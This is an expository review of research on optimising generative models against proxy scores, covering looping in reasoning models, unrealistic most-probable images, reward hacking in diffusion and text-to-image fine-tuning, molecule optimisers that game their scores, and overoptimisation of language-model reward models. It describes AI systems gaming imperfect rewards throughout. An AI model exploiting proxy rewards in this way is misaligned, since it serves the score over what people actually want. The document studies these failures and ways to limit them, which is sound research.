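Newer models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer provide a clearer case. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave several of these models problems from a school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if any run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. Under greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses. QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs it was trained on, looped in only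 4%. A perfect copy of QwQ-32B would have looped no more often than the original, so most of OpenThinker3-1.5B's looping must come from errors in learning.

Pipis and colleagues explain how such errors could arise. Suppose at some point in a proof the teacher takes the correct next step 70% of the time and restates an earlier fact 30% of the time. The student can't distinguish the correct step from four others, so maximum-likelihood training makes it split the 70% equally among the five, giving each 14%. Restating the fact is now the most probable move, and greedy decoding chooses it each time the situation recurs. With random sampling, the student still tries one of the five steps 70% of the time.

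Greedy decoding does not necessarily find the most probable text, so these experiments do not test exact modes. They do show that choosing the most probable option still causes problems in models newer than the translation systems of 2019. Larger models looped less, and ordinary instruction-following models looped little. All of the reasoning models looped less when Pipis and colleagues made sampling more random. Even then, the student's responses were longer than its teacher's, because randomness does not correct what the student failed to learn.

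### What the most probable images look like

For images, the evidence comes mainly from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. An exact search for the most probable image would take far too much computation, so Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, developed an approximate one. They let the model generate as usual until it reached a chosen noise level, then completed the image along a fixed path that leads to regions of high density. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, they compared each result with 512 ordinary completions of the same noisy image, none of which had a higher likelihood.

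The pictures with the highest likelihood were unrealistic. The search produced blank images when it took over at a high noise level, cartoon-like drawings at a moderate level, and blurred pictures at a low level. The training data contained no cartoons. So a model can draw excellent faces even though its most probable image doesn't look like a photograph, which complicates the dispute over the most face-like face.

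Karczewski and colleagues also blurred 192 photographs of faces to different degrees. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blurring raised it more. They measured how much information each picture contained by the size of its compressed file. Across the sharp and blurred versions together, there was a 97% correlation between lower information and higher log-likelihood under the model. Heavy blurring both shrinks the file and raises the likelihood, so the correlation could be weaker among ordinary photographs.

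A standard result in information theory helps explain the link with file size. An image with probability q needs about −log₂ q bits in the best code for that distribution, so the most probable images have the shortest descriptions. The coin example also applies here. A sharp photograph of a lawn is one of an enormous number of possible arrangements of grass. These share their probability, so each can be less probable than a blurred green rectangle, which has far fewer variants. We still see sharp lawns in samples because there are so many of them.

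Simple images may get higher probabilities only because of a quirk of the models. To test this, Guth and colleagues trained two networks on separate sets of photographs. The networks gave almost the same log-probability to each image, so the ranking does not depend on the particular photographs in one training set. Both networks had the same design, however, and could share a bias because of it. Still, the result makes it plausible that sparse photographs really are more probable than textured ones. We know less about the cartoons, because no training image resembles them. We therefore can't tell from the data whether their true density is high or the model has extrapolated badly.

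### Can the model's probability serve as a judge?

Developers can avoid bad modes by sampling, but they might still want to use a model's probability to reject unfamiliar outputs produced by a search for some other score. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues examined a simple version of this idea in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). Models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle images, gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to images like their training images. The paper concludes that likelihood alone can't identify a model's training data, and that the models seem to capture low-level statistics more than the content of an image. It leaves open whether this is a defect of the models.

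The same effect can occur with a model that is exactly right. Suppose that each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image follows an independent normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and that the model uses that exact distribution. Suppose also that the numbers in some unfamiliar images have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5. On average, the log-density of familiar images is 1,536 nats below the peak, while that of the unfamiliar images is only 384 nats below it. The model therefore assigns the unfamiliar images an average log-density 1,152 nats higher, only because they vary less.

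A better test would reject images whose likelihood is either too low or too high, meaning those outside the typical set. In this example the familiar images differ by only about 39 nats, so the test would easily catch the unfamiliar ones. It is likely to work less well for real photographs. Guth and colleagues found such a broad range of log-probabilities that a strange image could easily have an ordinary value.

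Rare flaws are even harder to detect. Suppose one in a thousand of a language model's outputs is flawed, and the flawed outputs are as varied as the sound ones. A flawed text is then about a thousand times less probable than a sound one, a difference of 6.9 nats. If the log-probability of each token varied independently with a standard deviation of one nat, the log-probabilities of sound 1,000-token texts would have a standard deviation of about 32 nats. Any threshold that passed most of the sound texts would therefore pass most of the flawed ones too. If the flawed output is always the same false sentence, that sentence may well be more probable than any sound text. A more basic reason for caution, given by Aboulalaâ (2026) in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, is that no term in the training objective refers to the world, so a probable statement need not be true.

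Comparing probabilities for the same image is more promising. A generative classifier uses Bayes' rule to label an image x:

p(y|x) ∝ p(x|y)·p(y)

It computes how probable the image would be under each label y and picks the label that makes the product largest. If blurring raises the probability by the same factor under every label, the choice stays the same.

Generative classifiers resemble people in some respects. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) reports a shape bias of 99% for Imagen, a text-to-image model not trained to classify images, compared with about 96% for people. Researchers measure shape bias with pictures that combine the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and count how often a classifier goes by the outline. Across 17 datasets, Imagen's errors also overlapped with people's errors more than any other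 tested model's did, though still substantially less than two people's errors overlap with each other.

Generative training may not be the only reason these models seem more human-like than ordinary classifiers, since they also differ in size, design and training data. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) kept all of these fixed and varied only how much the training rewarded modelling the images rather than predicting their labels. In each of six comparisons with people, the most human-like model was one that mixed the two aims. They also cite work in which removing fine detail from an ordinary classifier's input images gave it part of the supposed generative advantage.

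None of the six comparisons used images designed to fool the model. A judge of optimised outputs has to handle such images, because the search keeps whatever the judge overrates. Ordinary classifiers can fail on them completely, and Chang Ortega and colleagues note that changes too small to see, or patterns that people can't recognise as anything, are enough to fool them. Likelihoods can also be manipulated. Karczewski and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which adding a grey patch to an image raised the likelihood a generative model gave it. Imagen's human-like errors on ordinary test images are therefore weak evidence that it would judge optimised images as people do.

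## What happens when image and molecule generators are optimised for a score?

Some of the best early evidence for learned priors comes from attempts to find out what image classifiers have learned. A researcher picks one output of the classifier, such as its score for "goldfish", starts from random pixels and repeatedly changes them to raise that score. This usually produces a pattern that the classifier labels with great confidence but no person would recognise. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen and colleagues (2016) used an image generator G and searched for the latent z that maximises the classifier's score r(G(z)), instead of the pixels x that maximise r(x). People could easily interpret the resulting images.

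The generator kept the search away from the meaningless patterns, even though the classifier was no harder to fool, because a change to z alters whole shapes and textures in ways that the generator learned from real images. The failure that Soares and Erdil expected comes from searching all possible combinations of pixels, but an optimiser can search over z instead.

This protection depends on z staying similar to the inputs the generator received in training. If z consists of 512 independent numbers from a standard bell curve, its length (the square root of the sum of their squares) is nearly always between 20 and 25. A search guided only by the score could increase z's length to 40, where training did not constrain G's output. Rescaling z to a normal length after every step prevents this, but some inputs of normal length may still give bad images.

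### Steering a diffusion model

Most recent experiments use diffusion models. As Kim and Sim (2026) explain in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, training starts by mixing a real image x₀ with random noise ε:

x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε

The number a_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t increases, so x_t ranges from a nearly clean image to nearly pure noise. A network learns to estimate ε from x_t. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and estimates the noise in it. Solving the equation for x₀ then gives a rough estimate of the clean image. The model mixes this estimate with slightly less noise than before and repeats the process, often for about 50 steps.

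Developers can bring in a score at several points:

- Guidance leaves the network unchanged and shifts the image at each step in the direction that raises the score. This is the method behind Cannell's argument.
- Noise optimisation also leaves the network unchanged. It generates a complete image, works out how the score would change with the noise, adjusts the noise and generates the image again.
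- Reward backpropagation works out how the score of the finished image depends on the network's weights, then changes the weights.
- Reinforcement learning changes the weights too, but needs only the score itself and not its gradient, so it works with scores such as the number of objects that a detector finds.

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, give the details for reinforcement learning. They treat each denoising step as an action, with a reward only after the last one. For each prompt the model draws a group of 24 images, and image i gets the advantage

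A_i = (R_i − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

where R is the proxy reward. Training then makes the steps that led to above-average images more probable. The division can cause trouble. If the 24 rewards differ only in the third decimal place, it stretches these differences to the size of real ones, and the model learns from noise in the score. He and colleagues found that leaving out the division reduced reward hacking somewhat, though not enough to solve the problem.

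### Bad images from an unchanged generator

Noise optimisation is a good test of how much protection a learned prior gives, because it leaves the trained generator unchanged. In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) ran it on Stable Diffusion v1.5 for 50 rounds, using an existing method, DNO, that already penalises improbable noise. When they prompted for a fly and optimised an aesthetic score, the image scored well but did not show a fly. Optimising for darkness produced an almost black picture without the white cat in the prompt. When they optimised for a small file size, a blue pig faded into a nearly blank image.

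These searches could adjust about 1.6 million numbers, twice as many as the image has colour values. They changed the noise at all 100 denoising steps, and Stable Diffusion v1.5 uses 16,384 numbers per step for a 512-by-512 image. Zhai and colleagues also prove that similar noise inputs can lead to different distributions of images, so limiting how much the noise changes doesn't limit how much the image changes.

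Their remedy, MIRA, penalises changes in the images themselves. It subtracts from the reward an estimate of the KL divergence between the images that the optimised noise produces and those that the original noise produces. The reward is as flawed as before, but the prior has more influence. On a measure of distance from 900 ordinary Stable Diffusion images, MIRA's outputs scored 0.063 and DNO's scored 0.281. In a study with 100 participants, people preferred MIRA's images to DNO's 80% of the time, but only 56% of the time with a larger model, SDXL. MIRA's images also earned lower rewards because they stayed closer to the base model.

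*MIRA* does not show that limits on noise are useless in general. Kim, Kim and Ye (2026), in *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models*, train a second network to make a small correction to whatever noise the generator receives, and rescale the result to its original length. They derive an upper bound on the KL divergence between the corrected noise and ordinary noise:

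KL ≤ (η²/2σ²) · average of ‖μ(z)‖²

Here μ(z) is the correction the network proposes for noise z, η sets its scale, and σ is the spread of added random noise. A generator that always turns the same noise into the same image cannot increase a KL divergence, so the bound also applies to the images. This is consistent with Zhai and colleagues' proof, which concerns the distance between individual noise inputs. A search that settles on one input has an infinite KL divergence from the bell curve, even if it stays close to its starting point.

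This gentler method produced modest improvements. SDXL-Turbo's average score on PickScore, a reward model trained on people's choices between images, rose from 21.9 to 22.7. Methods that used 800 generations per image reached about 23.0 to 23.2. In a separate experiment with another model, SANA-Sprint, the score on a test of whether pictures contain the right objects in the right places rose from 0.67 to 0.70, although the corrections had not been trained on that test.

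### Distorted objects under every reward

Fine-tuning changes the generator, so images that were once unusual can become typical. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in Janus-Pro-1B, which builds an image token by token instead of removing noise. They trained the model with reinforcement learning for about 3,000 steps, using several rewards. HPS predicts which images people will prefer, GDino uses an object detector to check that the requested objects are present, and ORM evaluates whether an image matches its prompt. They also tried combining HPS and GDino.

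Most rewards improved the measures closest to them and made others worse. Training on HPS raised the aesthetic scores but made the model worse at including the right objects. Training on GDino or ORM had roughly the opposite effect. Three of the eight measures, including PickScore, did not rise consistently under any reward. In the HPS run, the measures began to collapse shortly after step 1,200, so Hong and colleagues plotted only the results from before the collapse. Combining HPS with GDino gave steadier results but did not remove the problem.

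The HPS reward led to images with garish colours, while GDino and ORM led to plain scenes with the object in the middle. Every reward also produced distorted objects, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. The images in each pair had the same prompt, but only one was distorted. HPS gave the undistorted image the higher score in only 108 pairs. Guessing would get about 101 right, give or take 7, so HPS was practically useless for telling them apart. A popular aesthetic score did worse than guessing, with 84 right. GDino gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, as we might expect if both contained the right objects. When a reward is unaffected by distortion, optimisation can still spread distortion that comes with brighter colours or more recognisable objects.

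Some benchmark results nevertheless improved. On WISE, where the language model GPT-4o rates the images, all of these rewards raised Janus-Pro-1B's realism score. The larger Janus-Pro-7B started with a higher score, and two of the rewards lowered it.

| Reward used in training | 1B model | 1B, with artefact detector | 7B model | 7B, with artefact detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | – | 0.55 | – |
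| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| GDino | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| HPS and GDino | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

This is probably because the small model's images were so poor that even a crude reward improved them, while the larger model's images were good enough to be made worse. If so, reward hacking would become more of a concern as base models improve. But two model sizes are too few to show a trend, and GPT-4o may miss some of the same faults as the rewards.

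### Improving the score

Hong and colleagues' remedy is to repair the score with an artefact detector, and the columns with the detector show the results. They instructed an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to say whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts, and used the probability of "no" as an extra reward. A program refined the wording of the instruction on about 200 example images. The detector gave the undistorted image the higher score in 161 of the 202 pairs, and adding it to the reward raised realism in every comparison in the table. The aesthetic ratings usually fell, because the colours became less exaggerated. But the detector is a proxy too. It ranked the distorted image higher in 39 pairs, and a longer search could exploit those errors.

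Kim and Sim also work on the score, but without new data. They liken reward hacking to an adversarial attack, in which a tiny change to an image makes a classifier give the wrong label. They measure a reward's sharpness by how far it can fall when the image changes by at most a small distance ρ. While they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on HPS, sharpness correlated at −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward, another model of human preferences. This is weak evidence about causes, because any two quantities that drift steadily during training will be correlated.

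The better evidence is that training against sharpness helped. In place of r(x), Kim and Sim maximise approximately the lowest reward near x:

r(x − ρ·∇r/‖∇r‖)

The gradient ∇r points in the direction that raises the reward fastest, so this formula scores the image after a small step in the opposite direction. An image can't score well under this formula if its original high score depends on a precise arrangement of pixels. The method also makes a similar small change to the generator's weights.

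With a training method called AlignProp, ordinary fine-tuning raised HPS from 23.6 to 24.9 but lowered PickScore from 20.6 to 20.2. The robust version raised HPS to 32.0 and PickScore to 21.5. Since it scored higher even on HPS, the original reward, the drop in PickScore under ordinary fine-tuning was not simply a result of reaching a high HPS in this case. The robust version's advantage in PickScore was much smaller on the newer Stable Diffusion 3, at most 0.2 points.

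Most of this evidence comes from other reward models, which may share the faults of HPS. In Hong and colleagues' test, ImageReward gave the undistorted image the higher score in only 133 of 202 pairs, so a rise in ImageReward doesn't guarantee that the objects are intact. Kim and Sim also collected judgements from 17 people, but they say this study is too small for firm conclusions.

### Staying close to the prior only where the score is doubtful

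A KL penalty makes good images less likely if the base model rarely produces them. GARDO, a method by He and colleagues, therefore applies the penalty selectively. For each image, it calculates the share of other images in the batch that score lower on the proxy reward, then subtracts the average share that score lower on two other reward models. A large difference suggests that the image's proxy score is too high. Only the images with the largest differences, about 10%, receive the penalty.

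GARDO was tested on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with two proxy rewards, one for legible text and one for composition (the right number and arrangement of objects). The next table compares scores on these rewards with scores from HPSv3, a model of human preferences that was not used in training. The two middle rows come from runs without the division by the standard deviation.

| Training | Text: proxy reward | Text: HPSv3 | Composition: proxy reward | Composition: HPSv3 |
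|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

On text, GARDO matched the proxy reward of the run without a penalty and kept HPSv3 at the base model's level. On composition, it avoided most of the damage, but HPSv3 still ended below its starting value, whereas the ordinary KL penalty raised HPSv3. He and colleagues also report good results on two other quality measures, Aesthetic and ImageReward, but these are less independent because GARDO uses the same two models to decide which images to penalise.

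GARDO thus uses the prior to make its repair and the other scores to decide where to apply it. It also replaces the prior during training, making the current policy the new reference model whenever the policy has moved a set distance from the old one or after a set number of steps. This helps the model learn things that the base model could hardly do. After training on pictures of one to nine objects, it drew ten objects correctly in 38% of cases, compared with 1% for the base model and 9% with a strong ordinary KL penalty. But repeatedly replacing the reference removes any fixed limit on how far the model can move from the original, as Cannell's proposal to keep retraining planners would.

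### Molecules that score well and are useless

Chemists use generative models to propose new drugs, and the scores used to optimise these models have similar weaknesses. A popular test score rewards molecules that dissolve more readily in fat than in water and seem easy to make. *Grammars and reinforcement learning for molecule optimization* (2018) reports that, without a penalty for leaving known chemistry, the search added as many aromatic rings as it could. This raised the fat-solubility part of the score but made the molecules look harder to make. The search then attached large numbers of halogen atoms, which offset the apparent difficulty. The score rose about tenfold, but the molecules did not look useful. They still had too many halogens under a weak penalty. A strong penalty lowered the scores, though they remained above those of an earlier leading method.

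Searching a learned latent space did not prevent such failures. *We Should at Least Be Able to Design Molecules That Dock Well* (2020) used docking scores, which are a program's estimates of how tightly a molecule will bind to a protein. Two of its generators were autoencoders, which compress a molecule into a list of numbers and reconstruct it from the list. One autoencoder's best-scoring molecules were macrocycles, which contain very large rings, and the other's were long chains without rings. REINVENT, a generator trained with reinforcement learning, achieved much better docking scores.

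A tighter restriction can work better. *Realistic molecule optimization on a learned graph manifold* (2021) found that most earlier optimisers had learned to repeat one pattern. Its own method keeps the search within a learned region of realistic molecules, and still scored at least as well as the best existing methods. But staying close to the data is not enough to make a generator useful. *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a set of notes, points out that standard tests do not detect a model that merely copies its training molecules with tiny changes.

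Other results suggest that a good score matters more than a good prior. *Deep learning for molecular design*, a 2019 review, describes how reinforcement learning can make a generator drift and lose what it has learned about viable molecules, though the drift should be in a good direction if the reward is good. *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models* (2024) partly supports this. Optimising the docking score alone produced greasy molecules with little practical value. The researchers then added a retrosynthesis program, which looks for a sequence of reactions that would make the molecule. They could optimise the combined score even when the program could find no route to any molecule in the generator's training data. The paper's journal version also warns that simpler estimates of how easy a molecule is to make can be misleading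 once the search moves away from familiar chemistry.

Renz and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, drew attention to a way of detecting this kind of failure. Their score came from a model that predicts whether a molecule will act on a chosen protein. According to *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, Renz and colleagues split the known molecules into two halves. They used one half to train the model that guided the search and a control model that differed only in its random seed, and the other half to train a second control. The search raised the guiding model's score well above both controls' scores, and the gap widened as the search went on.

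The gap between the guiding model's score and a control's score can show how much of the guiding model's score is error. Suppose the guiding model's score is a molecule's true activity plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. If the search finds a molecule that scores 4 units above average, we should expect its true activity to be only 2 units above average. A control with independent errors would also score it about 2 units above average, so the gap would be about 2, which matches the expected error. If the control shares some of the guiding model's errors, the gap will underestimate the error.

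*Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* reproduced the result for three proteins with three search methods. *Explaining and avoiding failures modes in goal-directed generation* (2021), an earlier version of the work, attributes it to the predictive models rather than the search. The published version supports this, as it found the same bias among the top-scoring 5% of ordinary molecules that no search had produced. That is a good reason to improve the predictors first. The search may still contribute, however, because the gap grew during optimisation, and a predictor that is adequate for ordinary molecules may be inadequate for those a search selects.

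*Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning* provides a more favourable example. It used a score learned from chemists' preferences, with lower values meaning better molecules. The researchers optimised a pretrained generator in both directions and produced 500 molecules. Minimising the score gave reasonable, drug-like structures, while maximising it gave long floppy chains and reactive groups. This judgement is based on inspecting some of the examples, so it is weak evidence of what a longer search would find.

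### Proteins and plans

Kim and colleagues also applied their noise corrections to a generator of protein backbones, the folded chains without their side groups. The reward came from one model that produces amino-acid sequences for a backbone and another that predicts how those sequences would fold. A backbone counts as designable if the predicted fold differs from it by less than 2 ångströms. The share of designable backbones rose from 15% to 31% for one generator and from 29% to 42% for a larger one. The generated backbones also became slightly more alike.

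For the smaller generator, a separate search for each protein, with 480 reward calculations per protein, reached only 28%. A small, learned shift can therefore do as well as a long search, at least on this score. But the same two models supplied both the reward and the test, so we can't tell whether more of these proteins would fold correctly in a laboratory.

Diffusion planners are closer to the systems that Cannell and his critics had in mind. Their trajectories also become less realistic under strong guidance, as Cannell acknowledged. When a plan is unrealistic, its actions may not have the predicted results. If the score rewards reaching a goal quickly, for example, the best-scoring trajectory may take a robot through a wall. Developers can catch many such errors by carrying out only the first few actions, comparing the outcome with the prediction and planning again. This works less well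 if an early action is irreversible, and it does not protect against a plan that is realistic but harmful.

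## How does quality change as a language model is optimised harder?

To find out when optimisation starts to do harm, researchers have to measure the true objective repeatedly as they optimise harder. For a language model, that objective is usually what people prefer, and collecting enough human judgements to draw a smooth curve is expensive. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI found a cheaper method, which several later studies have followed.

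### A reward model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers of a neural network) to stand in for the public. It scored pairs of answers, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair counted as preferred. They used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model for a proxy's score, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and plotted the gold score against the KL divergence from the starting model.

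Renz and colleagues had used control models in a similar way for molecules, but their control models could be as wrong as the model guiding the search. The gold model is right by definition, because the proxies have to predict its labels. The gap between the proxy and gold scores therefore measures the proxy's error directly, which is rarely possible with noisy human ratings.

All the models belonged to the GPT-3 family, and the main language model had 1.2 billion parameters. These models are small and old by today's standards, so the shape of the curves matters more than the exact numbers.

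### The curves of 2022

The gold score first rose and then fell under both methods. If d is the square root of KL(π||q), the averages followed these formulas:

best-of-n: R(d) = d·(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d·(α − β·log d)

R is the average gold score, on a scale where the starting model scores 0. The constants α and β differ between the two methods and can vary with the proxy. R rises faster at first when α is larger and starts to fall earlier when β is larger. The proxy score kept rising, roughly in proportion to d.

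Both formulas are fits to data. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 well. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the starting model, where it gives an infinitely steep gain. Later accounts sometimes alter the formulas. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) calls them a theorem and leaves the logarithm out of the reinforcement learning formula, which gives essentially the same curve as best-of-n.

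Because of the logarithm, reinforcement learning can go proportionally further past its peak than best-of-n before quality falls back to the starting model's level. With best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/2β and returns to that level at twice the peak distance, or four times the KL divergence. With reinforcement learning, quality peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to that level at e times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence.

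Suppose that the quality of best-of-n answers peaks at a KL divergence of 4 nats from the original model, which takes about 150 samples. Two-thirds of the peak gain would remain at 10 nats (60,000 samples), and the average answer would become worse than the original model's only beyond 16 nats (24 million samples). Reinforcement learning can move the model much further, because each update starts from the policy that the previous one produced. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates.

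KL divergence is a poor way to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases the divergence without affecting quality. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n to improve the answers, and also to make them worse. At equal proxy scores the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher gold score.

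Larger proxies and more data raised the peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than guessing. Training on four times as many different comparisons helped, but repeating the same ones four times did not. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less than the one with 1.2 billion, probably because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same divergence. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

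One question in the best-of-n runs was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The next table shows some of the answers that a small proxy selected.

| Samples drawn (n) | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
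| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

At n = 10, the right answer, a sponge, had the highest proxy score, but a larger sample contained worse answers with even higher proxy scores. The gold score for a single question moves up and down as n grows, and only averages over many questions give smooth curves.

If the random error and the goal are both normally distributed, harder selection does no harm, so the error can't explain the decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

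### Methods without a separate reward model

Many developers skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. It defines an implicit reward for each answer y,

r(y) = λ·log(π(y)/q(y))

where π is the model in training, q is the starting model and λ is a constant. For each pair, training lowers log(1 + e^(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂)))), where y₁ is the preferred answer. So there is still a proxy reward, but the language model itself now contains it.

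Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They trained models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and used GPT-4 to judge whether each summary was better than a human-written one. The share judged better rose and then fell as the models diverged further from the starting model. When this divergence was only loosely constrained, most runs peaked after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest model declined most, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO.

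The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, the shape for best-of-n, fitted about as well. The win rates are therefore good evidence that quality rises and then falls, but they only weakly support any exact formula.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the many answers that the comparisons leave unconstrained. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. The DPO loss is then lowest when A and B have equal implicit rewards. A model can achieve this by splitting its probability equally between A and B, but also by giving nearly all of it to C, which nobody has rated. In a small artificial task, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences missing from the data. Penalising length did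 not fix the problem in the summarisation runs, so a bias towards long answers was only part of it.

### How much optimisation the data can support

If a proxy goes wrong where it has too little data, the useful amount of optimisation should grow with the number of comparisons. Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for this. Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias proposed one in September 2026, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They prove that in a simplified model of training, every policy satisfies

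Δ ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here Δ is the policy's average gain in gold reward over the base policy, and σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward across answers. K is the limit on KL divergence from the base policy, in nats. M is the number of comparisons, and p is the probability that any given answer is a candidate for the prompt.

K limits quality because a policy within K nats of a blind choice can't be much more selective than best-of-n with about e^K samples. The best of e^K draws from a bell curve is, on average, at most σ√(2K) above the mean. M limits quality because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are candidates for the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so the policy can't do better on average than the best of those 2pM, however hard it searches.

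When σ = 1, K = 8 nats and pM = 1,000, the gain is at most √(2 × 7.6), or about 3.9. The limit uses 7.6, the logarithm of 2,001, because it is less than K, so a larger K can't raise the limit.

| KL limit K, in nats | Best-of-n with the same divergence | Bound if pM = 1,000 | Bound if pM = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 150 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 1,100 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 8,100 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
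| 12 | 440,000 | 3.9 | 4.5 |

More data raises the ceiling very slowly. Doubling the ceiling from 3.9 to 7.8 would require increasing pM from a thousand to about 8 trillion.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these pairs. They then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and either applied best-of-n or reweighted the answers by their proxy scores to imitate training with a KL penalty. They recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy reached.

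A curve of the form a + b·√(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks (R²). It still explained about 95% to 96% when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

These figures support the exact formula less than they seem to. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted almost as well, with an R² of 99.0% against 99.2%, and it fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. The two curves have nearly the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With correct labels, the square root did fit better for the larger proxies, and growth in proportion to M or √M clearly does not fit the data. The proof also assumes that each answer's gold reward is independent of every other's. A comparison then gives no information about answers outside it, but real reward models are useful because they generalise to new answers.

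When K exceeded what the data could support, the gold reward fell in the 2022 experiments. In the simplified model it levels off instead, if the proxy scores each answer at the gold reward we should expect from the data. An answer without data then gets an average score, so a search does not favour it over one with good evidence. A fall therefore suggests that the proxy gives high scores without evidence for them. The fits by Aouad and colleagues do not show whether the reward falls or levels off in practice, because they use only the peaks, with at most 8,192 samples.

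### More accurate judges can give worse training

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* that picking the reward model that agrees most often with the gold labels can be a mistake. A generative reward model is a language model that reads two answers and writes which one is better, sometimes after reasoning about them. The researchers trained judges for creative writing, some that reason first and some that don't, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. The training labels came from a gold judge with 32 billion parameters.

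The judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of human-written stories than the judges that answered directly. But when Raychev and colleagues used the judges to train other language models to write stories, the judge that answered directly led to a higher peak in quality, as rated by the gold judge, in seven of eight matched comparisons. The average difference was 126 points on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of that size means winning about two-thirds of the time.

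Quality also fell after its peak, by an average of 60 points with direct judges and 130 with reasoning judges. Reasoning may not be the cause of the larger fall, because the two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods. In a separate test, training with a reasoning judge that was 79.2% accurate worked better than training with a later version that was 82.3% accurate.

Larger judges generally helped, even when they were larger than the model they were training. The effect of the story-writing model's size was less straightforward. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, a 4-billion-parameter story-writing model peaked around training step 320, while an 8-billion-parameter one peaked earlier, around step 130. This need not contradict the 2022 finding about policy size, which concerned the KL divergence at the peak, not the number of steps.

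But harder optimisation did not always lower quality. When Raychev and colleagues used a direct judge and loosened the constraint that keeps the writer close to its starting model, the best gold rating rose from 357 at the tightest setting to 1,122 at the loosest. Those runs may have stopped before the decline.

### From worse answers to catastrophe

In these experiments, too much optimisation produces a poor summary or story. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies when it could produce a disaster. The agent in the paper knows its environment well and picks the policy whose outcomes score highest on a proxy reward. The reward depends only on the outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about.

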